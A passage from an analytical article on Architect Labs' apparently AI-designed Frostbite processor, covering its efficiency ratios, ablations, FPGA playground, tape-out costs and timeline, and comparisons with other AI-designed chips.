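| Quad at 800 MHz, the clock speed after synthesis | 4.9 times | 1.1 times |
| L3 nodes left out of the area, if they take up a quarter of the quad | 5.8 times | 1.3 times |

In all three cases the quad is several times as fast as the reference core and draws slightly more power. The second and third rows are hypothetical, and combining them would give 3.6 times the speed at 0.8 times the power. The exact speed is therefore uncertain, but it is fairly safe to conclude that the quad is much faster.

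The two ratios also give the power per unit of area without any need for the areas themselves:

8.77 ÷ 4.59 ≈ 1.9

The quad draws nearly twice as much power per square millimetre as the reference core, and all of it turns into heat, so which headline ratio matters to a chip designer depends on cooling. Suppose a chip filled with reference cores is already at the limit of its cooling. A chip of the same size filled with quads, with the same cooling, could run only about 52% of them at a time and would do 4.59 times as much work. With enough cooling to run all the quads, it would do 8.77 times as much.

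Both figures hold only if the whole chip has enough independent work and shared parts, such as the connection to main memory, are fast enough to support it. For a large chip running many separate tasks, performance per watt is usually the more useful ratio, because the chip tends to reach its power limit before it runs out of area.

### The energy breakdown and the ablations

PC Format shows the company's energy breakdown only as a chart, with no figures in the text. A breakdown of this kind divides a design's energy use among sources such as arithmetic circuits, local memories, the connections between tiles, the L3 nodes and leakage.

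Comparing this breakdown with the same one for the reference core would show where the saving comes from. Frostbite uses 0.218 joules for every joule the reference core uses, a saving by a factor of 4.59. If memories used 40% of the energy in both designs, they would save by that same factor, as would the other parts combined. If memories used 60% in Frostbite and 40% in the reference core, they would save by a factor of only 3.1, and other parts would account for more of the lead. Without the comparison, a small share in Frostbite could mean either that a part is efficient or that it has little to do.

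The ablations could show which features of Frostbite produced the saving. Neither Faisal nor TechSpot reports any figures from these tests.

Most individual features probably have a small effect. If the first version of Frostbite had matched the reference core, and the 37 changes the agents kept had produced its entire 4.59x lead, each change would have improved performance per watt by an average of 4.2% (4.59^(1/37) ≈ 1.042). But the first version may have been well ahead of the reference core, or behind it, and a few changes may account for most of the improvement.

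Running the ablations on both sets of programs would also help explain the gap between 6.02 and 3.83. A feature that raises the search average by 5% has probably been overfitted if the held-out average doesn't change, but is a real improvement if the held-out average rises by the same amount. Small effects on single programs would be hard to interpret, but a consistent pattern across many features would be fairly convincing.

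Removing one feature at a time can be misleading when two features deal with the same problem, as work stealing and powering down do with idle tiles. Suppose a busy tile draws 1 watt, an idle tile draws 0.5 watts if it stays on and nothing if it powers down, and moving work between tiles takes no time or energy. A task starts on one tile and would keep it busy for four seconds.

| Features present | Time | Energy |
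|---|---|---|
| Work stealing and powering down | 1 s | 4 J |
| Work stealing only | 1 s | 4 J |
| Powering down only | 4 s | 4 J |
| Neither | 4 s | 10 J |

In this invented example, removing either feature alone leaves energy use unchanged, so each would appear not to improve performance per watt. Removing both makes the task use 2.5 times as much energy. Frostbite has both features, so Architect Labs would need to remove them together as well as separately to measure what they contribute.

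## What Architect Labs plans before and after fabrication

Before fabricating Frostbite, Architect Labs plans to let anyone run programs on it in a public playground, TechSpot reports. The playground would be hosted on FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips the company already used for Redwood. The company also says it plans to compare Frostbite with more CPUs, get an operating system running on it, and release its RTL and instruction set. According to Faisal, it also plans tape-outs, which would show whether the simulated gains hold up on real chips.

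### What an FPGA can confirm

An FPGA contains many thousands of small lookup tables. A table with six inputs stores 64 bits, one for each combination of inputs, so it can imitate any logic circuit with six inputs and one output. The tables are surrounded by registers, blocks of memory, multipliers and a grid of wires with programmable switches. Loading a design fills in the tables and sets the switches.

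An FPGA loaded with Frostbite's RTL goes through the same register values in the same order as a 7-nanometre chip would, only more slowly. A program that takes 2 million cycles on the FPGA would therefore take 2 million on the chip and give the same answer, right or wrong.

This holds only if main memory responds after the same number of cycles. An FPGA might plausibly run at 100 MHz, which would make memory five times as fast relative to the processor as on a real chip at 500 MHz. Engineers can correct for this by adding an artificial delay to memory responses.

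The FPGA is much faster than software simulation. If a simulation of the RTL runs at 1,000 cycles per second, a program of a billion cycles takes more than 11 days. An FPGA at 100 MHz finishes it in 10 seconds. The playground could therefore run the SPLASH-2 programs at their regular sizes, along with programs much longer than the 25 kernels.

Outsiders could also choose the programs, which may be the playground's most valuable feature. If it reports cycle counts, a user could compare a convolution written in Vine with a C version run on a named core. That would test the speed component of the 23.12 figure for conv2d, but not the energy component.

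An FPGA can't show the power or area of a 7-nanometre chip because it builds the same logic from different circuits. A gate that needs a few transistors on an ordinary chip may occupy a whole lookup table on an FPGA, and each signal passes through programmable switches that add delay and use energy. In 2007 Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose of the University of Toronto compared FPGAs with ordinary chips on 90-nanometre processes. Circuits made only of logic and registers took up about 35 times the area on the FPGA and used about 14 times the dynamic power.

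Dividing the FPGA's power by 14 wouldn't solve the problem, because the penalty depends on the circuit. Memories and multipliers are ready-made blocks on an FPGA, so they lose much less than logic does. Suppose memory costs 3 times as much energy on an FPGA as on a chip, and logic 14 times as much. Take two designs that each use 1 joule on a chip:

| | Memory's share on the chip | Energy on the chip | Energy on the FPGA |
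|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 60% | 1 J | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 14 = 7.4 J |
| Design B | 30% | 1 J | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 14 = 10.7 J |

The two designs are equally efficient on a chip, but design A looks 1.45 times as efficient as the other on the FPGA. Frostbite and a conventional core probably differ in this way.

Engineers can still use an FPGA to improve a power estimate indirectly, by adding counters that record how often each tile is busy, idle or powered down over a whole program and feeding those counts into the power model. The counts would replace the short recorded stretches of activity that power simulations often rely on. They would also show how often tiles wake up, but not how much energy each wake-up takes.

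Other chip companies use FPGAs in a similar way. According to TechPowerUp's *Tachyum Readying First Tape-out of its Prodigy SoCs* (2023), the processor company Tachyum offered customers FPGA systems for evaluation, performance measurements, software development, debugging and compatibility testing, a list that does not include power.

### More CPUs, an operating system and the RTL

Comparing Frostbite with more CPUs would be most useful if they included at least one named CPU and at least one out-of-order core. Published comparisons between in-order and out-of-order cores vary so widely that Frostbite's lead over an out-of-order core could be anywhere from less than 2 times to 15 times. Testing one out-of-order core under the same conditions would replace that range with a measured figure, which would be much more useful than results from several more unnamed in-order cores.

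Running an operating system would test whether Frostbite is general-purpose in the usual sense. An operating system has to share the processor among programs, stop one program from reading another's data, and respond to signals from devices. On a conventional core, switching programs mostly means saving a few dozen registers. On Frostbite, a running program is a graph spread over the local memories of several tiles, and pieces of it move between tiles, so stopping the program and saving its state looks harder.

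Devices are also difficult to handle, because a disk has to receive its commands in the right order, but an interaction net lets independent operations happen in any order. Functional languages usually solve this by passing a token from each operation to the next, which can't start without it. This works, but it makes that part of the program sequential.

Linux is written mostly in C, so the company can't simply recompile it with a Vine compiler. A small new operating system seems more likely. It might need circuits that the benchmark kernels didn't, such as memory protection. If these circuits added 10% to the quad's area without slowing it down, performance per area would fall modestly, from 8.77 to about 8.0 times the reference core's.

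Releasing the RTL would let outsiders check more of the results than any other step short of fabrication. Anyone with the right software could synthesise the design, lay it out, and check its area and clock speed. If they also had the compiler and the 25 programs, they could repeat the cycle counts and estimate the power. Many would have to use ASAP7, so their figures would differ somewhat from the company's, but they could put an open-source core such as CVA6 through the same steps for comparison.

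The instruction set alone would be less useful for checking the benchmark results, because it would reveal little about Frostbite's gates and wires. Other people could use it to write compilers and simulators for the chip.

### What the company has said about tape-out

*Frostbite, la CPU progettata dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt* (Dosi, 2026) reports that in late November Frostbite existed only as a model and a 7-nanometre layout. The company's plans after that are less clear. Faisal paraphrases the company once as saying that matching the figures to real silicon "would take multiple tapeout loops", which describes the work without promising to do it, and once as planning "further tapeout loops".

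The safest reading is that Architect Labs intends to tape out Frostbite at some point. The word "further" could suggest that a tape-out has already taken place, but Faisal writes that no Frostbite chip exists. Faisal gives no date or factory. The 7-nanometre layout makes a 7-nanometre process the obvious choice, but the company could move the design to another process.

Architect Labs gave a more specific timeline when it announced its funding in June. It expected AI-generated designs to tape out on leading-edge nodes (the most advanced manufacturing processes) later in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M to let any company design its own AI*. It also said it had already deployed its system with semiconductor partners. The Next Web noted that nobody had independently verified either claim.

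That statement probably didn't refer to Frostbite. Factories have made 7-nanometre chips in volume since 2018, so few engineers would call the process leading-edge in 2026. The designs could belong to partners, who often keep a tape-out secret until they have a product to sell. Since June the company has presented two designs of its own, Redwood on an FPGA and Frostbite as a layout.

Architect Labs' team has the experience to fabricate Frostbite. The Next Web reports that the company's roughly 18 people had together taped out more than 80 production chips, by the company's count, before its AI system designed any. Measurements from a fabricated chip would also support the company's sales pitch. In its funding announcement, carried by Venture Capital Access Online, the company promises a world in which customers no longer "carry the risk of a failed tape-out".

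### From a finished layout to a measured chip

The times below are rough, typical times for a small test chip on this kind of process. Architect Labs has not published a schedule.

| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Final checks of timing, power supply and manufacturing rules | 1–3 months |
| Masks and wafers | The factory makes the masks and builds the chip layer by layer | 3–5 months |
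| Test and packaging | The factory rejects defective chips, and a packaging company mounts the good ones | 1–2 months |
| Bring-up and measurement | Engineers get the chip running, then measure speed and power | 1–3 months |

Sign-off involves several checks. One compares the layout with the gate network it is supposed to implement. Another finds shapes that the factory cannot print reliably, such as wires too close together. Timing analysis covers slow and fast transistors, high and low temperatures, and the range of supply voltages. A test chip also needs parts that a processor core may not include, such as a clock generator, external connections, and circuits for finding manufacturing defects.

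A factory projects each layer onto the wafer through a patterned plate called a mask. A 7-nanometre process uses roughly 80 masks, and a common rule of thumb is a day to a day and a half of factory time per mask, or three to four months in total. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon* puts the cost of an advanced mask set at tens of millions of dollars. A $20 million set would use up most of the $24 million that Architect Labs raised in June.

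A shared run, called a shuttle, is the affordable alternative. It puts several people's designs on one wafer, as Hadidi explains in *Taping Out ASICs*. A factory can usually print at most 858 square millimetres in one exposure. All 16 Frostbite tiles together take up at least 3.2 square millimetres, so a test chip might need 5, or about 0.6% of that maximum. Its proportional share of a $20 million mask set would be about $120,000. The real price would be considerably higher, since the organiser also has to pay for wafers and unsold space, but a company of this size could afford it. A shuttle typically returns tens or hundreds of chips, enough for measurements but not for a product.

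University projects go through the same stages on older processes. According to Purdue University's *Tape Outs*, the dice (chips cut from the wafer) of one Purdue microcontroller passed their manufacturing test at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and the students received packaged chips for functional testing in September 2019. The group taped out its next design in February 2020 and another in June 2021. A company would normally move faster than a student team, but it also has to wait for the factory.

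Bring-up begins with basic checks, such as whether the chip draws a sensible current and whether its clock runs. Engineers can load programs only after these checks. The benchmark programs are so short that their energy is hard to measure. At 500 MHz, a program of 150,000 cycles finishes in 0.3 milliseconds, too quickly for a meter that takes 1,000 readings per second. Engineers would run it in a loop for several seconds and divide the total energy by the number of runs. The data may then stay in the caches from one run to the next, so engineers would need to measure the reference core the same way.

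The quad also needs its own power connection, or the reading will include the power used by everything else on the chip. This is easy on a test chip but harder on a commercial reference chip, which may supply several cores through one connection. Engineers would then have to estimate a single core's power by comparing readings taken with that core busy and idle.

One working chip, even with bugs, would be enough for a first measured ratio, as long as a quad could run the test programs. SemiAnalysis writes that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production and that each revision needs new masks and adds months, but the ratio could be measured on a chip that never goes into production.

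Matching the models to real chips takes longer. If the first Frostbite chip used 20% more energy than predicted on every program, a single correction would fix the model. If it used 5% more on one program and 60% more on another, the company would have to find and fix the faulty part of the model, then test the new version on a second chip. Like the held-out programs, the second chip would provide data that nobody had used to adjust the model. This is probably why the company speaks of several tape-outs.

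The stages add up to 6 to 13 months per loop. If Architect Labs taped out Frostbite in January 2027, the first measurements would probably arrive in the second half of that year. Better design agents would shorten this only slightly. Reuters' *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell custom chip* (2026) reports that designing a custom chip now takes roughly two years. If agents could reduce that to two weeks, design would take up well under a tenth of each loop, and most of the remaining time would be outside the company's control.

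### Other processors designed by AI

At least one AI-designed processor has already been fabricated. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described it in the 2023 paper "Pushing the Limits of Machine Design". Their system generated a RISC-V processor from examples of inputs and correct outputs in under five hours, about 1,000 times as fast as a human team by the researchers' estimate, according to The Decoder's *Chinese researchers show CPU designed by AI*.

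Slashdot's *Chinese Researchers Used AI To Design RISC-V CPU In Under 5 Hours* adds that the chip was a 65-nanometre design that could run at up to 300 MHz. It ran Linux and the integer programs in SPEC's 2000 benchmark suite, which is good evidence that it worked. The circuit's reported accuracy was 99.99999999999%, or one error in 10 trillion. Even this accuracy is no substitute for a proof, because if that rate applied to every clock cycle, a 300 MHz processor would make a mistake about every nine hours.

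The Chinese chip was slow, matching an Intel 486 on the Dhrystone benchmark. The 486 family ran at around 25 to 33 MHz in 1991, so if the Chinese chip needed its full 300 MHz to reach that performance, it did about a tenth as much work per cycle. In 2025 the same academy's QiMeng project described a successor comparable to Arm's Cortex-A53, which is dual-issue and in-order, like Frostbite's reference core.

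Agents chose Frostbite's architecture, whereas two human architects wrote the specification for Redwood, Architect Labs' earlier AI accelerator. The AI system then produced Redwood's RTL, tests, firmware and drivers in under two weeks, Architect Labs announced in August. The company demonstrated Redwood live at the Design Automation Conference and has run open-weight language models such as Qwen on it.

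According to the announcement, the first RTL the company moved from simulation to the FPGA contained no bugs, and tests of every block had reached over 95% coverage. Coverage measures how much of a design the tests exercised, so it doesn't prove that the untested behavior is correct. But running a language model takes a very large number of operations, so a serious error in the main circuits would probably have shown up. Frostbite has no comparable public demonstration yet, but the playground would provide one.

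Redwood's efficiency figures are weaker evidence because they are projections for a Samsung process. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection", which seems fair. The FPGA measurements are a good basis for the speed in cycles, but the power estimate still depends on a model of Samsung's circuits.

VerCore, the RISC-V processor that the startup Verkor's agent Design Conductor designed, is at about the same stage as Frostbite, with a layout but no fabricated chip.

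| Design | Source of the architecture | Most advanced public result | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences CPU | RISC-V instruction set, circuit generated from examples | Manufactured chip, 65 nm | Up to 300 MHz |
| Redwood | Specification by two human architects | AI models running on an FPGA | 250 MHz on the FPGA |
| VerCore | RISC-V instruction set | Layout, ASAP7 research kit | 1.48 GHz, estimated |
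| Frostbite | AI agents | Layout, 7 nm | 500 MHz, estimated |

VerCore's agent finished in 12 hours, according to TechSpot, but had an easier task because RISC-V already had software. Its work was also much easier to check, because RISC-V has public test programs and trusted simulators. An engineer can run the same program on VerCore and on a simulator and compare the results after every instruction. Frostbite's agents had to create the instruction set, the compiler and the circuit together. If they built the same mistake about an instruction into both the compiler and the circuit, their own tests may miss it. Programs from outside users on the FPGA playground would be more likely to expose it.
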